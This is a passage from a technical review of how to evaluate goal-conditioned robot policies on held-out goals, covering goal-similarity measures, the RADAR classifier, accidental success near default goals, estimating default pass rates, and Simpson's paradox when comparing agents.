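For a robot with a map, a route planner can do the counting. Otherwise, the evaluator can train a network to estimate V* from recordings. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a practical version that picks K landmark states from the recordings and represents each goal by its distances from them. Two goals are close if their lists of distances are similar. The paper distinguishes these learned distances from exact ones. The two probably differ most where recordings are scarce, which is often where held-out goals lie.

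Even an exact count of the steps between two goals can be misleading. An arm that has just pressed the left of two buttons needs only a few steps to press the right one, but a policy that always presses the left button will fail whenever the command names the right one.

### Similarity of the instructions

For written commands, the simplest measure is word overlap, the number of different words two commands share divided by the number of different words that appear in either. Another is the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings, lists of numbers a language model produces to represent meaning.

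An embedding threshold and a language model's equivalence check don't guarantee that two commands mean the same thing, even together. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) generated rewordings of LIBERO instructions and kept those that passed both checks. One of the researchers then read the 240 rewordings used in the tests and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. That is one person's judgement, but it suggests evaluators should read their rewordings themselves.

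Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, measure how far a rewording departs from the original:

paraphrase distance = 1 − (½ S_K + ½ S_T)

S_K, the keyword similarity, matches each content word in the original with the most similar word in the rewording and averages the similarities of these pairs. S_T, the structural similarity, depends on how many edits it takes to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's, ignoring the words.

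The formula is meant for comparing two commands for the same task. It gives a misleadingly small distance between "put the bowl in the drawer" and "put the bowl on the stove", which are different tasks. The two sentences have the same grammar, so S_T = 1. "Put" and "bowl" match perfectly, and the best match for "drawer" has similarity c, so S_K = (2 + c)/3. The distance is then (1 − c)/6, which is at most 0.17 unless c is negative.

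Wording can affect policies even when the task stays the same, so it is still worth recording. Kim and colleagues reworded only the instructions of LIBERO's Goal suite, and seven model configurations lost between 22.8 and 51.9 percentage points. The loss depends on how researchers build the rewordings. OpenVLA-OFT lost 33 points on LIBERO-Para but only 10.4 with Li and colleagues' rewordings, which keep every object reference. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), in which models scored between 51% and 82% on LIBERO-Para, also concludes that a single figure for language robustness would depend heavily on the choice of rewordings.

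The list of trained instructions must also include any paraphrases used in training. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) describes a small policy trained on 20 paraphrases of each of 40 instructions. A test command may be much closer to one of those 800 paraphrases than to any of the original 40 instructions.

### Whether the same actions would work

For default-goal collapse, it matters most whether the actions that achieve the trained goal would also achieve the test goal. The most direct way to check is to replay the recorded actions of the nearest demonstration in the test scene and apply the test goal's success test. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* uses this kind of replay as a baseline. *APT* (2026) reports that replaying training trajectories fails on LIBERO-PRO's tasks with swapped positions or a new target object, so a policy can't pass them by repeating a memorized movement.

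Replay can make a test goal look farther from the trained goals than it is. If a cup stands 3 cm from its recorded position, a replayed grasp may miss it, even though a small correction would fix the grasp.

Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018), in *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, compare the actions that a trained policy chooses for two goals:

D_Act(g₁, g₂) = E_s[ KL(π(a | s, g₁) ‖ π(a | s, g₂)) + KL(π(a | s, g₂) ‖ π(a | s, g₁)) ]

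KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and E_s averages over states. In the paper's illustration, houses A and B stand close together, but a car must take completely different roads to reach them, so the actionable distance between them is large. Houses B and C require similar driving, so the actionable distance between them is small.

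An evaluator should calculate D_Act with a planner or another policy that can already reach its goals, not with the agent under test. If that agent has fully collapsed, it chooses the same actions for every goal, so the distance between any two goals would be zero. Averaging over states can also hide important differences between goals. For example, the delivery robot takes the same route to the dock and to an office door 3 m away until the last few metres, so the average distance between these two goals is small.

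*VLAMotor* (2026) describes a related score that could mislead in the same way. The score checks whether the policy's predicted action matches the expert's actions in the training samples nearest to the test input. A policy that repeats a scene's usual task could appear well supported by its training data by copying the usual action.

A policy can predict similar actions for a reworded command and its original and still fail the task. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared the actions that policies predicted for reworded and original commands on the ten tasks of LIBERO's Goal suite. SmolVLA's action for a reworded command was closest to its action for the correct original command in 51.6% of cases, compared with 10% by chance, but it completed only 4.5% of the reworded tasks.

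### Where the measures disagree

The next table applies the four measures to pairs of goals. The word overlaps are calculated from the commands, and the last row assumes that the bowl is the only container in the scene.

| Pair of goals | Outcome distance | Steps between outcomes | Word overlap | Would the same actions work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dock and a point 40 cm away | 0.4 tolerances | 1 | – | Yes |
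| The dock and a point behind the wall | 1.5 tolerances | 48 | – | No |
| "Put the bowl in the drawer" and "put the bowl on the stove" | Many tolerances | Many | 0.43 | No |
| "Put the bowl on the stove" and "place the container on the cooktop" | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Yes |

The drawer command has more word overlap with the stove command than the stove command's own paraphrase does. An evaluator who grouped test goals by wording would therefore put the drawer command in the "near" group and the paraphrase in the "far" group, even though a policy that always puts the bowl on the stove would fail the drawer command and pass the paraphrase.

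It is therefore best to record more than one measure for each test goal. The actions a test goal shares with trained goals are the most informative about collapse, while similarity in wording helps explain why a policy fails a task whose actions it has already learned.

### RADAR

With thousands of demonstrations, nobody can compare every test task with every trained one by hand. Gao and colleagues automated the comparison in a system called RADAR (Retrieval-Augmented Data Analysis for Robotics). It takes the first camera image and the instruction of a test task and compares them with a chosen dataset in three steps:

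1. **Retrieval.** A vision-language-action model converts the test task and every demonstration into embeddings. RADAR keeps the k demonstrations with the smallest cosine distance to the test task, with k = 20 in the main experiments.
2. **Comparison.** A vision-language model compares the test task with each retrieved demonstration. It checks for visual differences, such as lighting, object colour or background, and for behavioural differences, such as an object's position, shape or type. Any behavioural difference makes the pair "behavioural". If there are only visual differences, the pair is "visual", and if there are none, it is "in-distribution".
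3. **Classification.** The test task is in-distribution if at least one retrieved demonstration is an in-distribution match. Failing that, it is visual if at least one is a visual match, and otherwise it is behavioural.

A visual task therefore requires a familiar movement in a scene that looks different, while a behavioural task requires a movement that no demonstration in the dataset shows.

The researchers use a robot policy for retrieval because its embeddings should change more when the required movement changes than when only the appearance does. They checked this with the instruction "put utensil on plate". Replacing a knife with a fork or a spoon whose handle had the same shape and position gave cosine distances of 0.021 and 0.064, while moving the knife gave 0.145. Very large visual changes can break this pattern. In a similar test, a series of edits ending with a granite counter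 gave a distance of 0.201, more than the 0.130 for moving the knife.

For the main experiments, Gao and colleagues recorded three families of tasks on ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot. They held out 50 to 100 tasks per family and built the datasets so that they knew each held-out task's correct class. The table gives RADAR's accuracy with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the vision-language model.

| Task family | In-distribution | Visual | Behavioural | Overall |
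|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 94.9% | 82.7% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| Unzip a lunchbag | 93.8% | 71.4% | 54.0% | 72.8% |
| Fold a dress | 98.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 55.2% |

RADAR did no better than chance on the visual and behavioural dress tasks, since guessing among the three classes would be right about a third of the time. More than 96% of the retrieved sets contained a demonstration the model needed, so retrieval was not the main problem. The model had trouble with subtle differences, such as a slightly rotated lunchbag or a dress of another size.

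Most of the errors made test tasks look closer to the training data than they were. Of 197 behavioural tasks, RADAR classified 37 as visual and 18 as in-distribution. Its classification rule contributes to these errors because a single false match is enough to make a task look closer. If each of 20 comparisons had an independent 5% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Requiring two matches raised accuracy on the dress from 55.2% to 71.0% but lowered it on pick and place from 92.5% to 84.7%. In a stratified evaluation, these errors would put difficult tasks among the familiar ones and make the gap between the groups look smaller.

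The researchers also compared RADAR's classifications with the labels of existing benchmarks. On 35 tasks built around BridgeData V2, a public collection of robot demonstrations, RADAR agreed with the human labels on 27 (77.1%). Most disagreements involved subtle visual changes. None of the retrieved BridgeData demonstrations showed the exact behaviour a test task needed, so with that dataset alone, RADAR would have classified every task as behavioural. The agreement came from a small set of extra base tasks that the benchmark's policies had also trained on. Because a task's class depends on the dataset used, it means little unless the evaluator also names that dataset.

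On a private ALOHA 2 dataset of over a million demonstrations, RADAR sometimes classified a task as visual because people were standing in the background, although the benchmark's designers had called it in-distribution. RADAR's label is arguably more accurate in these cases, but a bystander doesn't change which movement the robot should make.

RADAR has two gaps that matter for default-goal collapse. It doesn't treat changes in wording as a separate kind of novelty, although rewording alone can halve a policy's score. It also doesn't account for how often a goal occurred in training, since one matching demonstration makes a task in-distribution. The left cup in Fang and colleagues' three-cup experiment had a single demonstration, so it would count as in-distribution even though the robot rarely picked it up.

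### A failing goal beside a successful one

Florensa and colleagues assume that a policy trained on enough goals in one area will learn to reach the other goals in that area, and will at least occasionally reach goals nearby. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, found large differences in success between neighbouring goals.

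Dash trained agents to reach any cell of an 8 × 8 grid by moving up, down, left or right, with a reward only on arrival. Training lasted 500 episodes with every goal equally likely, so each goal came up about eight times on average. Dash then tested every combination of start and goal. The mean success rate over 20 training runs was 0.44, and individual runs ranged from 0.26 to 0.67, although they differed only in their random seed.

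To find out what produced these averages, Dash drew a graph for each goal. For a given goal, the trained agent always makes the same move from a given cell, so each cell has one arrow to the next cell. Following the arrows leads to the goal, to another cell where the agent gets stuck, or to an endless loop.

One trained agent reached the goal at (3, 4) from every starting cell. The goal at (4, 3) is only two moves away, but from most starting cells the agent got stuck in a loop elsewhere in the grid and never reached it. Both goals were used in training, so an agent can fail even on a test goal at zero distance from a trained one. The agents had trained only briefly, though, and longer training might have satisfied Florensa and colleagues' condition of "enough goals".

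The loop may not be a default goal, because an agent that circles between cells is not competently reaching a goal from training. Dash also did not check whether the end points were popular training goals. The result is evidence about closeness to trained goals, but it does not measure how common default-goal collapse is.

Local goal support, a measure taken from the trained policy, predicted failure much better. It is the share of a goal's neighbouring cells from which the agent's next move enters the goal. If it is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from any other cell, because every route must pass through a neighbour. Dash counted a success rate below 25% as failure, and predicted it whenever local support was 0.5 or less. About half of the goals failed. The rule identified 92.9% of them, and 92.1% of its predictions of failure were correct.

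High local support doesn't guarantee success, because an agent that starts far away may never reach the goal's neighbourhood. Goals with full support had a mean success rate of 91.5% in the main experiment but 58.6% when the agents learned from complete episode returns instead of step-by-step updates. The measure also relies on a small grid with predictable moves, so it would need adapting for a robot that sees through cameras.

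Robot policies show a similar mismatch between familiarity and success. In *Embodied Interpretability*, π0.5 never put a ring on a square peg or cups on a holder, although it had trained on both tasks. On unseen tasks, it succeeded in 24% of episodes on average. Evaluators should therefore report how close each test goal is to the trained goals beside its success rate, and should not assume that an agent can reach a goal because it succeeded on a close one.

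### When the training data are secret

Every measure of distance to trained goals requires a list of those goals, but developers increasingly train robot policies on private data. An outside evaluator can still measure the distance from a test goal to the nearest trained goal in whatever data are public, such as the fine-tuning set. This is an upper limit on the true distance, because the private data may contain a closer goal. Public data can therefore establish that a test goal is close to a trained goal, but not that it is far from all of them.

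The evaluator can make this comparison without the tested policy. Gao and colleagues used existing policies to embed demonstrations that those policies had never trained on, and the publicly available π0.5 was among the best at finding relevant ones.

Some tests, including the shuffled-goal control, need no training data. Li and colleagues ran this control on three policies and four LIBERO suites and found that rewording the instruction reduced success only where the control showed that the policy depended heavily on the instruction. An evaluator who sees no drop in success from rewording should run the control before concluding that the policy understands paraphrases, because the policy may be ignoring the instruction.

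*Colosseum V2* (2026) tested policies with reworded, missing and replaced instructions. One policy, ACT, lost almost none of its success rate, and the researchers suspect it ignores language. Another, π0.5, lost 64% of its original success rate on two-armed tasks with paraphrases, 72% with no instruction, 88% with another task's instruction and 91% with random words. This order is consistent with greater losses for less familiar input, but it can't separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from the effect of requesting the wrong task.

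The policy's confidence is a poor substitute for training records. Li and colleagues tested the original OpenVLA with its exact training instruction and three rewordings at each decision. Its confidence was highest with the training instruction 37% of the time, not much more than the 25% expected by chance. Policies' internal activity can also mislead, since Jiang and colleagues could accurately read the requested object from it even when the policies went for a different one.

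If the agent repeatedly picks up the same object when the command names another, that object is probably its default in that scene. The evaluator can then measure each test goal's distance from this observed default without knowing how the agent acquired it. Success on goals far from the default would show that the agent does more than repeat it. But without the training data, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent had generalized to those goals or had already trained on them.

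## Accidental success on held-out goals near frequent ones

An agent that pursues its default goal can pass the test for a different goal by accident. For example, a delivery robot sent to a point 40 cm from the loading dock passes even if it just drives to the dock. This looks like generalization because the robot never trained on that exact point. Such accidents happen when two goals' tolerances overlap, when the agent crosses the target on its way elsewhere, or when the success test checks only part of the outcome.

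### Overlapping tolerances

Suppose the robot always stops exactly at the dock, and the evaluator spreads test goals evenly over a circle of radius R around it. The robot passes whenever the goal lies within the tolerance ε of the dock. If ε is no larger than R, the share of goals it passes is the ratio of two areas:

accidental success = πε² / πR² = (ε/R)²

With a tolerance of 1 m and goals up to 2 m away, the collapsed robot passes 25% of the test. Doubling the tolerance to 2 m raises the pass rate to 100%. For goals in three dimensions, such as gripper positions, the exponent is 3, so a tolerance of 5 cm and goals up to 10 cm away give a pass rate of 12.5%.

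The robot still succeeds by accident on a quarter of the goals if it stops anywhere within 1 m of the dock, because on an open floor the 1 m circle around its stopping point stays inside the 2 m circle of goals. The result depends more on the goals being spread evenly over that circle. If an evaluator instead picks a random direction and then a random distance between 0 and 2 m, half of the goals fall within 1 m of the dock, and accidental success rises to 50% for a robot that stops at the dock.

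Evaluators sometimes change the tolerance for good reasons without measuring this effect. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) tests general-purpose models that search buildings for an object. It counts a stop within 1 m of a marked viewpoint as a success, whereas the original evaluator required 0.1 m. On open floor, this makes the passing area 100 times larger.

### Targets on the route

Some tests pass an episode if the agent comes within the tolerance at any moment, so every goal near the route can pass. A straight route of length L sweeps out a rectangle 2ε wide with half a circle at each end:

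swept area = 2εL + πε²

A 10 m route with a 1 m tolerance covers about 23 m², or 5.8% of the delivery robot's 400 m² floor. The stopping point alone covers 3.1 m², or 0.8%. These percentages assume that the test goals are spread evenly over the whole floor, including the area around the starting point, and that the route stays at least 1 m from the walls. A winding route of the same length covers no more area than a straight one.

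Accidental success is most common for goals near the dock, because every route ends there. Suppose the dock is in the middle of the floor and the robot starts at least 5 m away, equally often in every direction. A straight route to the dock passes within 1 m of a goal 2 m from the dock in 17% of episodes, and within 1 m of a goal 5 m from the dock in 6%. If the robot has to stop at its goal to succeed, both success rates are zero.

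In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) recommended scoring an agent only where it signals that it has finished. Otherwise, they argued, an agent could "merely stumble upon the goal". *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) required this signal for success in object search.

The scoring rule can greatly change a result. *IntentionNav* (Qian, Li et al., 2026) gave agents indirect requests such as "I need to rinse these ingredients" and recorded their distance from the hidden target at every step. The agents came within 2 m of the target at some point in 68.7% of episodes but ended within 2 m in only 24.9%. They identified the right type of object in only 48.3% of episodes, so many of them probably passed near the target while looking for something else. Some of the difference may also come from agents that recognized the target and then wandered off.

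CoinRun has the same problem, because an agent that runs to the end of the level may touch the coin on its way. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible and counting the times the agent would have touched it.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a simpler baseline that moves right and jumps at random. With coins in random places, it collected 55.5% of them, and an ordinary trained agent collected 59.1%. The trained agent was tested on 50,000 levels, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. But the researchers saw the agent run past coins and jump against the right-hand wall, and they suggest it scored higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A baseline that is less skilled than the agent therefore underestimates how often the agent succeeds by accident.

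### Tests that check part of the outcome

A success test can also pass the wrong behaviour because it omits a check, as the original Cube test did with the gripper. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, every task ends with a bowl on a plate. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) points out that the scene contains two identical bowls and that the instruction determines only which one to move. If the success test accepted either bowl, a robot that always moved the same one would pass all ten tasks.

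A stricter test can check the intermediate steps. In one *LIBERO-Agent* (2026) task, the robot must rotate three bowls among three plates, using a fourth as temporary storage. The same three plates hold bowls before and after the task, so a test that only checked for a bowl on each plate would pass a robot that did nothing. The benchmark instead records the four transfers in order and requires the fourth plate to be empty at the end.

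### Estimating the default pass rate

Geometry gives a rough idea of accidental success, but real routes bend and real success tests have several conditions. It is better to measure the default pass rate, b(g), which is the share of default-behaviour episodes that pass the test for goal g. An evaluator can do this in four steps:

1. **Find candidate defaults.** List the most frequent training goals, then run the agent with an empty or uninformative goal and record what it does.
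2. **Record default behaviour.** Command each candidate default from the test's own starting states, using several random seeds.
3. **Score every episode against every test goal.** Apply the full success test, including its time limit and any stopping rule.
4. **Calculate the rate.** For each test goal, divide the number of passes by the number of episodes.

The third step needs no further runs, because scoring each of the 200 recorded episodes against each of the 50 test goals gives 10,000 results. If the test counts success at any point in an episode, the recording has to include the whole episode. It should also continue to the time limit after the agent reaches its default goal, because in the real test the agent would still be moving. If different test goals have different scenes, each goal should be scored only on episodes from its own scene.

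Fang and colleagues found a default by mapping where π0.5 grasped over 50 trials. When it was given no instruction, its grasps still clustered around the object of the scene's training task. But a robot that takes coordinates may have no empty goal, since an input of (0, 0) tells it to drive to a particular corner. The evaluator should instead send it to several remote points and see where it ends up.

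Even an empty instruction needs checking, because Jang and colleagues found that one software library replaces it with "Perform the task." before it reaches the GR00T model. They also tried "do something" and "xxx", and each policy's most frequent task stayed the same. But adding "if no task is given do not move" changed the task that five of the six policies carried out.

Their experiment comes close to the full procedure. They ran each policy from 200 starting states in the kitchen scene and checked the success conditions of all ten tasks after every step. Each task was designated in 20 episodes. A policy that completes a task without regard to which one was designated should match the designated task about a tenth of the time. The table compares this prediction with the results for an empty instruction.

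| Policy | Completed any task | Predicted match (a tenth) | Actual match |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, researchers' version | 63.0% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Evo-1 | 56.5% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, official version | 43.5% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The close agreement suggests that these successes were coincidences. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports the same kind of coincidence in OpenVLA-OFT. With gibberish or no instruction, the model completed the requested kitchen task in 10% to 13% of episodes, and only when the request happened to match its default.

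The average hides large differences between goals. With an empty instruction, the researchers' version of GR00T had a pass rate of 26% for putting the wine bottle on the rack and 22.5% for turning on the stove, but averaged 1.8% on the other eight tasks. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, Xie and Alanwar found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 61% to 64% of episodes with unreadable instructions. Individual tasks mostly had success rates near 0% or 100%, so 62% would be the wrong baseline for almost all of them.

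Jang and colleagues also found that the outcome from a single starting state often changed with the random seed, although the overall rates were stable. One recorded episode per starting state can therefore mislead about a single goal. Even zero passes in 20 episodes is compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 14%.

### Too many candidate defaults

If an agent has several defaults, b(g) should be a weighted average:

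b(g) = Σ_d w_d × b_d(g)

Here b_d(g) is the pass rate for goal g when the agent pursues default d, and w_d is how often it falls back on that default. The runs with an uninformative goal give a first estimate of the weights w_d.

Using the highest b_d(g) instead, as a cautious choice, can greatly inflate the estimate of accidental success. Suppose the evaluator lists 30 possible default destinations for the delivery robot, all more than 2 m apart and away from the walls. A robot that always drives to one of them passes for goals on 0.8% of the floor, but the 30 tolerance circles together cover 24%. Taking the highest rate would count success anywhere in that 24% as accidental. The problem is worse if the test includes trained goals and every trained goal is a candidate default. Each trained goal then has a highest pass rate near 1, because the list includes the goal itself.

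Random error further inflates the highest measured pass rate. If 20 candidate defaults all have a true pass rate of 5% and the evaluator records 20 episodes for each, the highest measured rate will average about 16%. The evaluator should therefore choose the defaults and their weights before scoring the test goals, and treat the highest rate only as an upper limit.

The weights may also be wrong, because an agent can behave differently with an unfamiliar command than with none. Some agents have a default that changes with the command, such as the π policies, which reach for where the requested object used to stand. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* describes a possible example. SmolVLA had to pick up one of five objects, each in a part of the table where it had never stood in training. It grasped something in 31 of 100 episodes. If it had chosen at random, it would have grasped the requested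 object about six times, but it never succeeded. A policy that reached for the object's old positions would always find another object there or nothing. An evaluator who recorded only one fixed default would not predict this result, so the evaluator also needs to check where the agent went in the test.

### Following the command and reaching the goal

Once b(g) is known, a simple model shows how to read the success rate on each goal. Let q be the share of episodes in which the agent follows the command, and c(g) its success rate on goal g when it does. In the remaining episodes it pursues its default. Its overall success rate is then

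s(g) = q × c(g) + (1 − q) × b(g)

In this formula, c stands for skill, whereas in the correction for chance it stood for the chance level. Full collapse means q = 0, so s(g) = b(g) for every goal. The evaluator should check this equality goal by goal, because the averages of s(g) and b(g) can match even when the individual rates don't.

The next table applies the model to the collapsed robot, the clumsy robot and one in between, which follows half of its commands and reaches the goal in 90% of those cases.

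| Test goal | b(g) | Ignores commands | Follows half | Follows all, clumsily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm from the dock | 95% | 95% | 92.5% | 65% |
| At the edge of the dock's tolerance | 45% | 45% | 67.5% | 65% |
| Far corner | 0% | 0% | 45% | 65% |

On the goal beside the dock, the robots rank in the reverse order of how well they follow commands. Success there is weak evidence about whether a robot follows commands, because a skilled robot that follows every command would also pass. In general, raising q by 10 percentage points changes s(g) by a tenth of c(g) − b(g). A goal is therefore most informative when the agent is good at reaching it and the default never passes. If c(g) and b(g) are equal, results on that goal can't be used to estimate q.

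If the evaluator knows c(g), rearranging the model gives

q = (s(g) − b(g)) / (c(g) − b(g))

Since c(g) can't exceed 1, the score corrected for chance, (s(g) − b(g)) / (1 − b(g)), is a lower limit on q whenever the agent does better than its default. Jang and colleagues gave the official GR00T the command for a different trained task in the same scene, and it completed that task in 96% of episodes. With an empty instruction, it completed the same task from the same starting states in 5%. By this formula, it followed at least 96% of the commands, so accidental success explains little of its score.

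The formula requires an accurate estimate of b(g). Armstrong and colleagues also used their company's own method to train an agent to seek the coin, and it collected 71.7% of the coins. Using that figure for c(g) and the 55.5% baseline for b(g), the ordinary agent's 59.1% gives q = 22%. But the researchers saw the ordinary agent running past coins, so their unskilled baseline is probably too low an estimate of b(g).

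The model also assumes that the agent either follows the command or pursues its known default. Xie and Alanwar tested π0.5 in LIBERO's Object suite with instructions for a different object from the one in the scene's original task. It completed the requested task in 28% of episodes, the original task in 30% and neither in 42%. In that 42%, the agent may have attempted either task and failed, or done something else entirely, and the success rates don't distinguish these cases.

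### Goals that the default never passes

When b(g) = 0, the model reduces to s(g) = q × c(g). No success then comes from the default, but the success rate is still only the product of following and skill. A score of 40% fits an agent that follows 40% of its commands and always reaches the goal when it does, one that follows every command and reaches the goal 40% of the time, or one that follows half and reaches the goal on 80% of those. The evaluator can conclude only that q and c(g) are both at least 40%.

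Recording which goal the agent pursued, even when it failed, is the most direct way to separate goal-following from competence. Jiang and colleagues did this when they requested a different object in a familiar scene. In simulation, π0.5 made a committed attempt at the requested object in 13.0% of trials and completed the task in 11.5%. On a physical robot, the figures were 10.8% and 5.8%. If an attempt counts as following the command, c(g), the success rate when the agent pursues the requested goal, was about 88% in simulation and 54% on the physical robot. The policy followed instructions nearly as often on the physical robot as in simulation but was much less likely to finish the task, so success rates alone would make it seem to follow instructions half as often.

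If there is no such record, a pair of goals that are equally hard to reach can help. Suppose a robot succeeds in 92% of episodes on a goal beside the dock, where b(g) = 95%, and in 54% on a distant goal, where b(g) = 0. If q and c are the same for both goals, subtracting one equation from the other gives

0.92 − 0.54 = (1 − q) × 0.95

so q = 0.6 and c = 0.54 / 0.6 = 0.9. The assumption that q is the same is a strong one, since an agent may follow commands more often close to goals it trained on. This estimate is therefore a weaker form of evidence than watching where the robot went.

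### Dropping goals, tightening the test or reporting both groups

The simplest remedy is to drop the test goals that the default often passes. Langosco and colleagues did something similar with agents that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They excluded mazes where the agents had to cross the red line to reach the gem, and in the remaining mazes the agents chose the gem 89% of the time. Dropping such cases makes the remaining successes easier to interpret, but it can leave too few goals for a useful test. OpenVLA-OFT passes nearly all of LIBERO's Object suite without a usable instruction, so almost every standard task there would have to be dropped. The success rate on the remaining goals also wouldn't reflect everyday use if most real deliveries are near the dock. And since agents have different defaults, dropping goals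 separately for each agent would give each a different test.

Tightening the tolerance keeps all the goals but makes the test harder for agents that follow commands. Suppose a faithful robot's stopping error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m in each direction. It stops within 1 m of its goal 86% of the time, but within 0.5 m only 39% of the time. For goals spread evenly within 2 m of the dock, the same change lowers the collapsed robot's accidental success from about 25% to 6%. The ratio between the two robots' success rates grows, but most of the faithful robot's episodes now count as failures. Anderson and colleagues suggest a default tolerance of twice the agent's body width and recommend also reporting results over a range of tolerances. If accidental success is common, the score on goals near the default should fall sharply as the tolerance shrinks, but so will the score of an agent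 that follows commands imprecisely.

A smaller tolerance can't help if the default produces exactly the outcome that the test checks. If a robot always puts the same bowl on the plate, the test has to check which bowl it is, and if an agent crosses its target on the way elsewhere, the test has to require it to stop there. Changes like these are usually better than a smaller tolerance because they lower a faithful agent's success rate less, as long as the instruction specifies what the test requires.

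Reporting both groups is the best general choice. The evaluator keeps every goal and the original success test, but reports separate success rates for goals that the default often passes and goals that it rarely or never passes, along with the average b(g) for each group. The first rate measures how often the agent reaches goals near its usual destinations, whether by following the command or by accident. Claims about following commands should rest on the second rate. Goals with intermediate b(g) are best listed individually, since putting them in either group would mix accidental successes with real ones.

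## Simpson's paradox and other pooling effects when agents are compared

An average success rate over near and far goals can be misleading about a single agent, and it can also rank two agents in the wrong order. An agent can even have the lower average despite doing better on both near and far goals.

### The kidney-stone data

Simpson's paradox occurs when one option does better than another in every subgroup but does no better, or even worse, after someone pools the subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives an exact definition. Let A_i and B_i be the success rates of options A and B in subgroup i. The data show the paradox if

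A_i ≥ B_i in every subgroup, but A(pooled) ≤ B(pooled)

and at least one of these inequalities is strict.

The standard real-world example of Simpson's paradox compares two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and a newer method that removes the stone through a puncture in the skin. Dai and Wang (2025) give the counts for 700 patients in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*.

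| | Puncture | Open surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 234 of 270 (87%) | 81 of 87 (93%) |
| Large stones | 55 of 80 (69%) | 192 of 263 (73%) |
| All patients | 289 of 350 (83%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |

Open surgery did better on both small and large stones, but the puncture method did better overall. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* explains that doctors tended to choose the puncture method, which was newer and less aggressive, for smaller stones. Smaller stones are easier to treat, and they made up 77% of the puncture cases but only 25% of the open operations. Stone size also affected success more than the choice of treatment did. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* puts the success rate at 88% for small stones and 72% for large ones, a gap of 16 points, compared with 5 points between the treatments.

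### Two robots with different tests

Suppose delivery robot F usually follows its commands, while robot C usually goes to the loading dock whatever the command. Their evaluators chose test goals separately, one picking mostly far goals and the other mostly near ones.

| Robot | Success on near goals | Success on far goals | Near share of its test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 96% | 50% | 20% | 59.2% |
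| C | 90% | 10% | 80% | 74.0% |

F's average is 0.2 × 96 + 0.8 × 50 = 59.2%, and C's is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74%. F succeeds more often on both kinds of goal, yet C's average is almost 15 points higher.

This can't happen if both robots face the same mix of goals. Let w_i be the share of test goals in stratum i, the same for both robots. Then

S_F − S_C = Σ_i w_i × (F_i − C_i) > 0

because no term is negative and at least one is positive.

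Even with different mixes of goals, a reversal requires the weaker robot's success rate in its best stratum to exceed the stronger robot's rate in its worst, since each robot's average must lie between its own lowest and highest rates. C's 90% on near goals exceeds F's 50% on far goals, so a reversal is possible here. Default-goal collapse makes this condition likely to hold, because a collapsed agent can have a very high success rate near its default goal even if it almost always fails elsewhere.

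The mixes of near and far goals also have to differ enough for the ranking to reverse. If 20% of the goals in F's test are near, C comes out ahead only when more than 61.5% of the goals in its own test are near. If more than 87% of the goals in F's test were near, C could not come out ahead with any mix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal. But robot evaluations aren't random tables, and an evaluator looking for collapse expects a large gap in success rates between near and far goals.

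With a shared mix, the average also gives a fair idea of the size of the gap if the gap is measured in percentage points, because the overall gap then lies between the smallest and largest gaps in the strata. An overall odds ratio can fall outside the range of the odds ratios in the strata. Suppose one agent scores 90% and 50% in two equally large strata and another scores 50% and 10%. The first agent's odds of success (successes divided by failures) are nine times as high in both strata, but only about 5.4 times as high overall.

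### How test mixes come to differ

The simplest cause is that someone chose the goals to suit the agent. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) describes the same problem in hospital rankings, where a hospital can improve its figures by admitting less ill patients. In its invented example, hospital A has lower death rates than hospital B among both healthy and unhealthy patients. But A's overall death rate is 50%, compared with 40% at B, because A admits three times as many unhealthy patients as B does.

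Some agents choose their own goals during training. The method in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2023) favours goals that the agent has a middling chance of reaching. As the agent improves, its training goals get harder, so its success rate on them may barely change. Two such agents would also practise on different goals, so their training success rates would not be comparable.

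"Held-out" can also mean different things for different agents. If one developer trains a robot on 30 points spread over the floor and another trains one on 30 points around the dock, most of the floor is held out for both robots. But the first robot's held-out goals are mostly close to a trained point, while most of the second robot's are far from one. Their success rates on held-out goals would then come from tests of very different difficulty.

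Discarding episodes after a fair test can change the mix of near and far goals. Suppose F and C each receive the same 100 near and 100 far commands. F succeeds in 146 episodes, or 73%, and C in 100, or 50%. C fails on 90 of the far goals, and its operators discard 70 of those episodes as timeouts. C now has 100 successes in 130 episodes, or 77%, which puts it ahead of F overall. But F still has the higher success rate on near goals (96% to 90%) and on far goals (50% to 33%). C leads overall because far goals now make up only 23% of its episodes, compared with half of F's.

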